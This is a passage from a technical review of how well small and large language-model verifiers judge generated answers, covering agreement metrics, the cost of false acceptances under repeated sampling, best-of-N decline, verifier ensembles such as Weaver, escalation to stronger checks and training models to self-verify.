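Zhang and colleagues compared the programs' verdicts with each benchmark's official checks, after removing tasks whose checks were faulty. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and counted missing verdicts as wrong. Kappa was 0.79 for customer service tasks, 0.72 for software repairs and 0.47 for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents.

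The programs mostly failed by rejecting good work. On Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of the benchmark's own reference solutions. The model writes each program without seeing a solution, so it has to allow for every acceptable result, and the program may accept only one particular form. The official checks tended instead to accept wrong solutions. An earlier audit found this flaw in the tests for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs.

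However, the low rate of false acceptances may not carry over to real use. Zhang and colleagues constructed most of the attempts themselves, and many of the wrong ones were easy to recognise. In some, the agent had done nothing or had stopped partway through. The programs may accept an agent's own plausible mistakes more often.

Giving the model more information did not always help. For the customer service tasks, Zhang and colleagues supplied a library of business rules, a list of the evidence that the program would see, and nine principles for writing fair checks. The coding tool achieved a kappa of 0.79 with all three aids and 0.56 with none, but 0.25 with only the rules and the evidence list. Without the principles, the model added more checks, and these rejected more correct work.

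### With nothing to check against

Research proposals have no reference answer, and no quick test shows which of two is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how models choose between two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test contains 92 pairs in which the scores differed by at least two points out of five and the researchers were confident.

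Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, while other researchers would have agreed on an estimated 77%. With so few pairs, 60% is only about two standard errors above chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50%. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun of the test in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

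The test covered only frontier models, so it doesn't show how well small verifiers would do. It does show that a larger or newer model isn't always a better judge. The scores may understate what the models can do. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that the models wrote very little reasoning and could not search the web, and that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal.

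Models do much better when they can test their ideas. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments, saw the results and designed new ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, outperformed the human experts.

### When having the information is enough

Small verifiers do best when they are given the information they need. The clearest evidence is Yan and colleagues' experiment, in which Qwen3-4B was 1.8 points behind the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B when reference answers were provided and 5.8 points behind when they were not.

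The gaps in the other studies also tend to widen as the verifier receives less help, but this is weaker evidence because the studies differ in other ways. xVerify and MiniCheck were trained for their tasks and compared with general-purpose models from 2024, whereas the small judges of agents' work had no such training and were compared with the best models of 2026. Either difference could have widened the gap.

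FinanceBench and the coding records are the main counterexamples. In both cases the verifier had the evidence but had to calculate with it or piece it together from a long text. Having the evidence seems to be enough only if using it takes few steps and the verifier's training has prepared it for that kind of text.

A small verifier can also do well without extra information, as GPT-OSS-20B did on the proofs in *Hard2Verify*. It could reason at length and so work out some of what a reference proof would have provided. APRICOT's classifier did well on Vicuna's trivia answers partly by recognising hard questions. Neither long reasoning nor recognising hard questions is likely to work as well on Humanity's Last Exam, where Claude Haiku 4.5 did badly as a verifier.

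### Results by task

The rows of the table use different metrics, so their scores can't be compared. Random guessing gives 50% in balanced accuracy and in a choice between two proposals, but a judge that rejected every proof in Grayzel's sample would have agreed with the experts 71.5% of the time. F1 doesn't count wrong answers that the verifier rejects, and kappa isn't a percentage of correct verdicts.

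| Task | Verifier and size | Metric | Result | Comparison | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a reference answer, new datasets | xVerify, 0.5B | Accuracy | 95.5% | GPT-4o: 96.2% | 2025 |
| Match a reference answer, new maths datasets | xVerify, 0.5B | F1 | 80.0% | GPT-4o: 87.9% | 2025 |
| Judge a proof with a reference proof | Gemma-4, 31B | Agreement on pass or fail | 79.5% | Claude Opus 4.7: 85.5% | August 2026 |
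| Judge a proof with a reference proof | GPT-OSS, 120B | Agreement on pass or fail | 87.5% | Claude Opus 4.7: 85.5% | August 2026 |
| Check a claim against a document | MiniCheck-DeBERTa, 0.44B | Balanced accuracy | 73.1% | GPT-4 Turbo: 76.1% | 2024 |
| Check a financial answer against a document | MiniCheck-DeBERTa, 0.44B | Benchmark score (guessing: 50) | 50.0 | GPT-4 Turbo: 73.9 | 2024 |
| Check one requirement in a research report | Qwen3.5, 9B | Balanced accuracy | 88.1% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 94.7% | June 2026 |
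| Check one requirement in a coding record | Qwen3.5, 9B | Balanced accuracy | 71.6% | GPT-5.4: 89.4% | June 2026 |
| Check command-line work | Program written by a large model | Cohen's kappa | 0.47 | Official checks: 1 by definition | November 2026 |
| Choose the better research proposal | Claude Fable 5 (no small model tested) | Agreement with researchers | 60% | Other researchers: 77% (estimate) | August 2026 |

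## What missed errors cost when many answers are sampled

When a system can keep sampling answers, accepting a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a correct one. After a false rejection the generator gets another attempt, but a false acceptance ends the search and gives the user a wrong answer. On a hard problem, the generator may write a hundred wrong answers for each correct one, so even a verifier that catches most errors has many chances to accept one.

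### Extra attempts don't make an accepted answer more reliable

Suppose that a system samples answers to one problem until the verifier accepts one, up to N attempts. On each attempt, the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability c, accepts a wrong one with probability w, or rejects the answer:

c = p · TPR

w = (1 − p) · (1 − TNR)

Here p is the generator's accuracy on that problem. If the attempts are independent, the system returns a correct answer on attempt k with probability (1 − c − w)^(k − 1) · c, because the verifier must first reject k − 1 answers. Adding this up over all N attempts gives

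P(correct answer returned) = c / (c + w) · [1 − (1 − c − w)^N]

The part in square brackets is the probability that the verifier accepts an answer within N attempts. Dividing by it leaves c / (c + w), which is the verifier's precision on that problem and doesn't depend on N. Extra attempts therefore make the system more likely to return an answer, but have no effect on how likely that answer is to be right. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the same formula holds if the system draws all N answers first and returns one of the accepted answers at random.

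Suppose the generator gets a problem right 1% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The verifier's balanced accuracy is 90%, which would look good on most benchmarks. But the share of all samples that are correct and accepted (c) is 0.009, and the share that are wrong and accepted (w) is 0.099, so only about 8% of the accepted answers are correct.

| Attempts allowed | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
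|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 9.9% | 89.2% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 62.4% | 31.9% |
| 50 | 8.3% | 91.4% | 0.3% |

If the verifier accepted correct answers at the same rate but accepted no wrong ones, the system would return a correct answer 36% of the time within 50 attempts and 99% of the time within 500. If it instead accepted every correct answer but still missed the same share of errors, precision would rise only from 8.3% to 9.2%. For half of the accepted answers to be correct, the verifier would have to catch about 99.1% of the wrong ones.

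The limit applies to a system that returns an accepted answer without comparing it with others. If the accepted wrong answers were spread over many values, the correct answer could still be the most common, and a vote among the accepted answers would then find it. DiVeRSe's weighted vote takes advantage of this. A vote doesn't help if the generator keeps making the same mistake and the verifier keeps accepting it.

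### Best-of-N can get worse with more samples

With best-of-N, a single badly misjudged answer can decide the result. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than any correct answer, the system returns such an answer about 1% of the time with 10 samples, about 10% with 100, and about 63% with 1,000. A larger pool is also more likely to contain a correct answer, so accuracy can rise at first and then fall, as it did beyond 400 samples in the experiment by Cobbe and colleagues.

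Iyengar proves that as the number of samples grows, accuracy approaches the share of the highest-scoring answers that are correct. If nearly all of these are correct, more samples keep helping. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which error falls and then rises with the number of samples if the scoring rule differs enough from the true one.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured the decline with Llama-3.2-3B as the generator and a small reward model as the scorer. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

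In one example from Yu and colleagues, such a scorer placed a wrong response in the 99.8th percentile. Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The correct answer is the difference between Raymond's 200 pounds and David's 100, which is 100 pounds. The response halved David's amount instead of Sarah's and answered 50. Yu and colleagues attribute its high score to its long, step-by-step explanation. The response also ignored the required format for the final answer, so some of the decline in accuracy may come from formatting rather than reasoning.

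Best-of-N can still be a good method with a well-chosen N. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that a properly tuned version is optimal under mild conditions. However, they measure how often its response beats another response in a comparison, not how often it is correct. They also find that the method remains vulnerable to bad answers with high scores.

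*ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner et al., 2026) proves that sampling until acceptance does better than best-of-N for a fixed amount of computation, and that the two methods reach the same accuracy with unlimited computation. On software repairs, however, Iyengar found that best-of-N with 16 attempts beat the best acceptance threshold by 4.4 points. These results conflict less than they may seem to, because Iyengar tested only three thresholds in that comparison and counted it as a failure when the verifier accepted nothing.

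Training a model against a fixed verifier likewise favours answers that the verifier wrongly accepts.

### Whether a weaker model can catch up by trying again

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave the first full account of the limit on sampling answers until a verifier accepts one. They asked whether a weaker model with many attempts could match a single answer from a stronger model. Their verifiers were unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and compare its output with the expected output.

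The experiments used two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The tests that came with each set served as the verifier, and much more extensive tests determined whether a program was correct. Each model generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP. The experiments excluded tasks on which the original tests rejected programs that passed the extensive ones, so the verifier's only mistakes were accepting incorrect programs.

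In one task, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also turned each number into an integer, so that 2.5 became 2. The program still passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

If a strong model is right 85% of the time and only 80% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, no number of attempts will let the weak model match it. Stroebl and colleagues found that many weaker models were in this position relative to GPT-4o. A weaker model could still catch up if its accepted programs were right more often than GPT-4o's single answers, but this comparison favours the weaker model because GPT-4o didn't get to use the tests.

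Their results also show that when a system works on a mix of easy and hard tasks, programs accepted on later attempts are more likely to be wrong. Precision on each task stays the same from one attempt to the next, but the easy tasks drop out early because the verifier soon accepts a correct program. Later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where precision is lower.

Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. The generator is right 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and reject 75% of the wrong ones. The table, calculated from these figures, shows the percentage of all tasks whose first accepted program comes at each attempt.

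| Attempt | Accepted program is correct | Accepted program is wrong | Precision at this attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.9% | 11.0% | 84% |
| Second | 8.5% | 6.1% | 58% |
| Third | 2.8% | 3.9% | 42% |

Whether another attempt is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does compared with the good a correct one does. If the two are equal, the system should stop after two attempts, even if computation is free. If the harm is twice the good, it should stop after one. If the harm is more than about five times the good, it shouldn't try at all.

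The programs that the models actually wrote gave similar results. When the harm of a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models in the main comparison. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command families, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

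The mix of easy and hard tasks also complicates the verifier gain that Lu and colleagues proposed. In the example, precision across all tasks is 84% on the first attempt, but if the system kept sampling until it had an accepted program for every task, only 72% of those programs would be correct. Precision measured on single attempts gives too much weight to easy tasks, where the verifier accepts more answers, so it tends to overstate the accuracy that repeated sampling can achieve.

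### Why two measures of false acceptance move in opposite directions

Stroebl and colleagues found that false positives became less common as models improved, but Iyengar reanalysed their data and found the opposite. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the share of wrong programs accepted had a rank correlation of 0.97 with model accuracy.

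Of the two false acceptance rates described earlier, Stroebl and colleagues report the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar reports the share of wrong programs that are accepted. Iyengar presents the result as a replication, but it is a new finding from the same data.

Both trends can hold at once, as in the earlier example of generators A and B. Suppose that a weak generator is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and apply Iyengar's two rates to 1,000 programs from each:

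| Per 1,000 programs | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all accepted | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong but accepted | 13.5 | 31 |
| Share of wrong programs accepted | 1.5% | 31% |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 12% | 3% |

The different denominators therefore explain the apparent disagreement. A better generator's accepted answers still aren't necessarily more reliable. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls as the generator improves, but only if the verifier accepts a constant share of wrong answers. In the example, the share of wrong answers accepted rises 21-fold with the strong generator. That generator would have to be right at least 70% of the time for its accepted programs to be as reliable as the weak one's. If it were right only 60% of the time, 17% of its accepted programs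 would be wrong.

Iyengar's rates show that the tests caught nearly all of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs. Its accepted programs were often wrong mainly because it wrote so few correct ones. This also casts doubt on an explanation that Stroebl and colleagues suggest, that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests.

Because the verifier stayed the same, the rise from 1.5% to 31% supports the view that a stronger model's errors are harder to catch. Some of the rise may reflect the tasks rather than the programs, since GPT-4o probably failed on fewer tasks than Vicuna-7B, and those may have been the ones with the weakest tests or unclear instructions. For instance, one HumanEval task doesn't specify what a program should do with an empty list, and the extensive tests reject programs that report an error for it. GPT-4o was the strongest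 generator in the comparison, so the results don't cover the models of 2026.

### When a new threshold solves the problem

Verifiers that give scores behaved differently from unit tests. Iyengar compared 19 reward models on MATH-500 answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted a larger share of the 70B model's wrong answers than of the 8B model's. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, which is what chance would produce.

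These reward models gave higher scores to everything the larger model wrote, but its errors weren't consistently harder to tell apart from its correct answers. This makes it more plausible that leniency explains part of the drop in catch rates that Zhou and colleagues found, though two generators from one family are too few to show how much.

Operators therefore need to measure a verifier's error rates again whenever they change the generator. If the verifier outputs a score, they may be able to restore the old balance by moving the threshold. Unit tests have no threshold, so operators would have to write better ones.

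### Error rates that vary from task to task

A single pair of error rates can be misleading even for one generator. Iyengar studied 492 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The same 32-billion-parameter agent attempted each task 22 times, and a language model estimated the probability that each attempt was correct. The estimates were more lenient on easy tasks than on hard ones.

Iyengar used two to six attempts per task to forecast how often the system would return a correct repair with up to 16 attempts. When the forecast assumed the same verifier accuracy on every task, it was off by an average of 5.35 percentage points. Estimating how the verifier's error rates varied between tasks reduced the average forecast error to 2.74 points. A simple curve fitted to the early results was off by 6.70 points. But for best-of-N, the fitted curve was more accurate than Iyengar's method, with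 errors of 1.58 and 3.28 points respectively.

Better estimates of the error rates also led to better decisions about how strict the verifier should be. With only one attempt, the agent's repairs were correct 32.5% of the time. Requiring a score of at least 0.5 reduced the share of tasks with an accepted, correct repair to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct repairs. Iyengar's method used no verifier for a single attempt, a low threshold for two, and a higher one for four or more. Its choices averaged 0.33 points below the best option when it allowed for differences between tasks, and 2.36 points below when it didn't.

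These forecasts are reliable only if early attempts are typical of later use. In a separate test, Iyengar used results from the oldest of 175 software agents to predict how many tasks at least one of the newer agents would solve. When there were few old agents to learn from, every forecasting method predicted far too little success. Dorner et al. prove that results with little computation generally can't predict how best-of-N or sampling until acceptance will perform with much more, so a forecast that works for 16 attempts may fail for 1,000.

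## Whether the blind spots can be repaired

Running the same verifier again does not repair a blind spot, because it gives the same wrong verdict each time. Operators can instead add different verifiers, pass doubtful answers to a stronger check, or train the verifier better. Each of these methods can catch more errors but still misses some.

### Weighting verifiers by how they agree

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, which combines 33 reward models and language-model judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Averaging their scores works poorly because some verifiers are much better than others. When each was used alone to choose answers, their accuracy differed by up to 37.5 points. Weighting the verifiers using the correct label for every answer beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points, but few operators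 have that many labels.

Weaver uses labels for only about 1% of the questions, to estimate the share p of answers that are correct. It infers each verifier's reliability from how often it agrees with the others. Weaver first turns every score into an acceptance or a rejection and drops the least useful verifiers. It then assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent. Under that assumption, the share of answers that verifiers i and j both accept is

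P(both accept) = p · TPRᵢ · TPRⱼ + (1 − p) · FPRᵢ · FPRⱼ

where FPR is the false positive rate, 1 − TNR. A second equation sets each verifier's overall acceptance rate equal to p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR. Three verifiers that do better than guessing provide enough equations to work out all their rates.

Suppose half of the answers are correct, and verifiers A, B and C each accept half of all answers. If they were guessing, any two would accept the same answer 25% of the time. If A and B accept the same answer 41% of the time, and C accepts the same answer as each of them 29% of the time, the equations give A and B a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, and C a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4. An acceptance by A multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 9, while one by C multiplies them by only 1.5. Weaver combines all the verdicts this way and returns the answer with the highest probability.

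The method fails if verifiers share a blind spot. Suppose A and B have the same error rates as before but always make the same mistakes. They both accept the same 50% of the answers, and the equations give each a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0. Weaver would therefore treat both as perfectly accurate despite their shared errors.

In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

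| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| Majority vote | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 87.7 |
| Perfect selection | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 91.9 |

Weaver closed about four fifths of the gap between a majority vote and perfect selection. It closed only about a third of the gap when Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers and no verifier had more than 8 billion parameters. In that setting, average accuracy was 57.2% with a majority vote and 70.0% with Weaver, and would have been 97.4% with perfect selection. The smaller verifiers may not be the only reason for the weaker result, because the smaller generator also wrote fewer correct answers, which makes selection harder.

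On MATH-500, the best single reward model reached 94.4%, so one verifier would have been enough, although the researchers used the correct labels to identify it. On GPQA Diamond, the best single verifier reached only 61.1%, 11 points below Weaver.

Combining different models also helped more than prompting one model in several ways. On GPQA Diamond, using five different prompts with the best judge lowered its accuracy from 61.1% to 57.2%, while the five best judges together reached 65.2%.

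The GPQA result may not hold more widely. Iyengar used Weaver's published scores to choose among answers by Llama 3.1 70B. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time, depending on the number of samples. On a larger set of GPQA questions, the top-scoring answer was correct about 43% of the time, less often than an answer accepted by a single judge (46% to 49%).

The different questions and generator may explain the conflict. Another possible reason is that Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe a version of Weaver that groups questions by the share of generated answers that are correct. An operator without labels couldn't form those groups, so any result that relies on them would be too optimistic.

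### A small classifier that imitates Weaver

Running more than 30 verifiers on every answer takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained an encoder classifier, a ModernBERT with 396 million parameters, to predict Weaver's probability from the question and the answer. The classifier has less than 1% of the generator's parameters, and it reduced the computation for verification by 99.97%.

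It kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy on GPQA Diamond according to the paper's main text, or 98.7% according to its abstract. At the lower figure, it would choose a correct answer for about 71% of the questions, compared with Weaver's 72%, and so keep roughly 95% of Weaver's gain over a majority vote.

The test was small, however. The researchers trained the classifier on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. If they split the data by question, the test had about 40 questions, too few to measure a loss of one or two points. If they split it by answer, the training data included other answers to the test questions.

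Training a classifier to imitate Weaver also can't repair Weaver's blind spots. If all 33 verifiers accept a wrong answer, Weaver gives it a high probability, and the classifier learns to do the same.

### Errors that pass every check

Suppose a generator gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and 20 of its 100 wrong answers pass every available check. Even if the checks accept every correct answer and catch the other 80 errors, only 900 of the 920 accepted answers are correct, so precision can't exceed 97.8%.

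Han derives the general formula. If b is the share of wrong answers that every check accepts, then

highest possible precision = p / (p + (1 − p) · b)

The formula does not include the number of checks. To see how quickly precision approaches the limit, suppose that each check has a 25% chance of accepting any of the other 80 errors. The first check then accepts 40 of the 100 wrong answers. An operator who assumed independent errors would expect the second check to accept 40% of those 40, and each later check to accept 40% of the errors that remain. The last column shows the results if each check also rejects a random 10% of the correct answers.

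| Checks an answer must pass | Wrong answers left | Precision | Precision expected if errors were independent | Precision if checks also reject correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 95.7% | 95.7% | 95.3% |
| 2 | 25 | 97.3% | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| 3 | 21 | 97.7% | 99.3% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 20 | 97.8% | 99.9% | 96.4% |
| 10 | 20 | 97.8% | over 99.9% | 94.0% |
| 20 | 20 | 97.8% | over 99.9% | 84.5% |

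After three checks, more checks of the same kind achieve almost nothing. If they also reject correct answers, they lower precision, because they keep removing correct answers while the 20 errors remain. Han proves that this can happen even when the first check is useful.

The remedy is to reduce b with a different kind of check. If running a program exposed 10 of the 20 errors, the limit would rise to 900/910, or 98.9%. Verifiers from other developers can also help to the extent that they make different errors.

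An operator can test whether repeated verdicts are correlated by collecting two verdicts on each of many wrong answers. Measuring the limit itself takes far more verdicts per answer. A wrong answer that a verifier accepts 97% of the time will pass all of five checks in 86% of cases, so it looks much like one that always passes. It will pass all of 50 checks in only 22% of cases. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per answer could hardly distinguish the two situations, but 50 could. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, so the size of b has yet to be measured for real pairs of generator and verifier.

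### When most judges make the same mistake

A majority vote among judges is less strict than requiring every check to accept the answer. It catches more of the errors that fool a minority of judges, but lets through more of the errors that fool most of them. If each of nine judges independently has a 25% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, the majority will accept it about 5% of the time. If each has a 75% chance, the majority will accept it about 95% of the time.

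Iyengar measured both effects with eight language-model judges from the Weaver data. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one randomly chosen judge with a majority of nine random calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%.

A vote lowers precision on a question if it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by more than that of correct ones. This happened on 61% of the MATH-500 questions. Losses on those questions and gains on the others nearly cancelled out, and the eight extra calls changed the share of questions the system answered correctly by at most 0.3 points.

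On GPQA, the same change made the verifier accept a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. With 64 sampled answers per question, the system's accuracy rose by 4.8 points. Operators can't know which of these results they will get, but they could get a good indication by collecting several verdicts on each of a few hundred labelled answers.

### Passing doubtful answers to a stronger check

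A weaker verifier can leave some cases to a stronger check, such as a human expert. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best policy based on the weaker verifier's score uses two thresholds. The system rejects answers that score below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the stronger check.

The thresholds depend on what mistakes cost. Suppose a strong check costs 1 unit, accepting a wrong answer costs 20, and rejecting a correct one costs 5. If an answer's score w is its true probability of being correct, the expected costs are:

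- strong check: 1
- accept: 20 · (1 − w)
- reject: 5 · w

Accepting is cheapest above 0.95 and rejecting is cheapest below 0.2. Everything in between should go to the strong check.

The proof assumes that the small verifier is calibrated, but calibration alone doesn't make it useful. If 90% of answers are correct, a verifier that scores every answer at 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but the system would treat all answers alike. The scores also have to be close to 0 or 1 often enough for the system to skip many of the strong checks.

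In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and DeepSeek-Chat scored them. On the hardest MATH problems, the system reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 checks when every answer went to the strong check. The reduction in checks was greater on easier problems, where the scores separated correct from wrong answers more clearly. Between the easiest and hardest groups, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.64 for correct answers, but only from 0.33 to 0.26 for wrong ones. Much of the extra checking on hard problems therefore probably went to correct answers to which DeepSeek-Chat had given lower scores.

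In the second experiment, the model solved small Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap verifier only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Two thresholds, loose error limits (20%) | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| Two thresholds, strict error limits (1%) | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Strong check for every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |

With strict limits, the system came within about a point of full checking at 54% of the cost.

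The strong checks in these experiments used the correct answers. GPT-4o compared each MATH answer with the answer key, and a program compared each Sudoku digit with the solution. An expert reviewing a new problem has no answer key and may miss the same errors as the cheap verifier. DeepSeek-Chat is a large model and probably at least as good at maths as GPT-4o-mini, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when a weaker verifier checks a stronger generator.

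### Why confident mistakes get through

The two-threshold rule helps only with errors to which the small verifier gives intermediate scores. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, suppose the 20 errors in the blind spot score as high as the 900 correct answers, and the other 80 errors get intermediate scores. Those 80 go to the strong check, which catches them all. The system accepts the 20 without further checking, so precision is again 97.8%.

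Calibration doesn't prevent this. A verifier that scored all 920 accepted answers at 0.978 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would show only how many are wrong, not which ones. Finding one of these errors would take 46 strong checks on average. If avoiding a false acceptance is worth only 20 checks, the errors are not worth looking for. If it is worth more than 46, every answer should go to the strong check, and the small verifier saves nothing.

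A system that never checks its confident acceptances can't detect errors in them. Kiyani and colleagues also developed a version that sends a small random share of the confident cases to the strong check. It adjusts the thresholds to keep two error rates below limits that the operator chooses: the share of wrong answers accepted without a strong check, and the share of correct answers rejected without one. This version doesn't need a calibrated verifier. With both limits set at 5%, the measured rates were between 4.3% and 5.4%.

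Random checks are much better for measuring a blind spot than for removing it. Checking 5% of the 920 accepted answers would take 46 strong checks and find, on average, 1 of the 20 errors. The system would have to check about half of the answers it now accepts to halve the number of errors that get through.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all questions, as Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge. If 5% of the generator's errors concern drug doses, the system could accept all of them and still stay within a 5% limit.

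### Teaching a small model to verify

Early attempts to train small models to find their own errors had little success. Zhang and colleagues, in *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, kept the same model for revising solutions and changed only the verifier that decided which ones to revise. The table gives the percentage of problems that Gemma 7B solved.

| Verifier | GSM8K | Easy MATH problems |
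|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 36.3 | 27.1 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma 7B | 36.7 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4 | 42.5 | 39.2 |
| Correct labels | 47.4 | 44.2 |

Gemma could correct many of its mistakes once something else identified them. On GSM8K, 63.7% of Gemma's answers were wrong, but the fine-tuned verifier flagged only 27.9% of all answers, so it missed at least 56% of the errors.

A verifier that flags too many answers can be worse than one that flags too few. In a related test with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, using GPT-3.5 as the verifier lowered accuracy from 42.7% to 31.5%, while the small model's own verifier left it nearly unchanged at 42.8%. GPT-3.5 had the higher F1 score as a verifier (59.7 against 47.3), but F1 evidently didn't reflect the harm from revising correct answers into wrong ones.

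Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, got better results with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. At each training step, the model answered a batch of maths problems, and a program labelled its answers by comparing them with reference answers. The model then judged a selection of those answers, half correct and half wrong, and received a reward for each right verdict. Because the model wrote new answers at every step, it always practised on its current mistakes.

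The researchers also tested the models on solutions from a different generator, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is trained to reason at length. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Verifier | Before training | After training to solve problems | After training to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

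Training to verify helped the smallest model most, and the skill carried over to answers from a model that is almost certainly better at maths. Training to solve problems didn't reliably make the models better verifiers, and it made the 3-billion-parameter model worse. But for the largest model, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same result. The table gives only overall accuracy, so the trained models may have improved by accepting more correct answers instead of catching more errors.

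The practical gains were smaller. After training, adding the 1.5-billion-parameter model's own verdicts to a majority vote raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% on MATH-500 and didn't change it on Minerva, another set of maths problems. Before training, adding its verdicts had lowered accuracy on Minerva from 14.3% to 10.7%.

The training may also leave out some of the most important errors. Chen and colleagues dropped the questions that the model got wrong on every attempt, because they seemed too hard to learn from. But those are the questions on which a model is most likely to repeat one mistake and accept it each time. The experiments also covered only maths, and only models of up to 7 billion parameters.

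### Why the errors should come from the current generator

A verifier's rejections can push the generator towards mistakes that are missing from old training data. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which the verifier wrongly rejects a correct step and the generator switches to a different approach that contains a hidden error. A verifier trained only on recorded exchanges between the generator and an expert accepts this error because it has almost never encountered it, while a verifier that learns from the consequences of its own verdicts encounters it in training. For the same amount of data, the verifier trained on recorded exchanges can accept many more wrong steps, and the gap widens as the set of possible verifiers becomes more complex. The case is artificial, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

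Balcan and colleagues also show that removing false acceptances completely can cause many more false rejections. In some of their examples, allowing the verifier one more false acceptance during training prevents an arbitrarily large number of false rejections.

The test data should also come from the current generator, because old error rates may no longer apply. The most useful errors for both training and testing are those that the present verifier accepts, but finding them takes a lot of labelling. If 20 of every 920 accepted answers are wrong, someone has to label about 4,600 accepted answers to find 100 such errors. Labelling only the rejected answers would be easier, but it would miss all of these errors.

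### Who can label the errors of a stronger generator

Labelling doesn't always require someone as capable as the generator. Chen and colleagues needed only reference answers, and a program can test code or check a formal proof without being able to write either. Some answers, such as forecasts, can be labelled once the outcome is known. These methods work however strong the generator is, but they don't cover most essays, research proposals or informal proofs.

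Experts can label some of the rest if they have enough time. The mathematicians who marked the proofs in *Hard2Verify* spent about 16 minutes per step on average. Balcan and colleagues show that a collection of correct solutions can replace the expert during training, but only if each problem has few correct solutions and the collection contains all of them. A correct solution missing from the collection would count as an error.

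Developers can also plant errors in correct solutions, which gives them reliable labels, but the generator's own errors may be harder to notice than the planted ones. Another option is to use the combined verdicts of other models as labels, as Weaver does for its small classifier, but this passes on any errors those models share.

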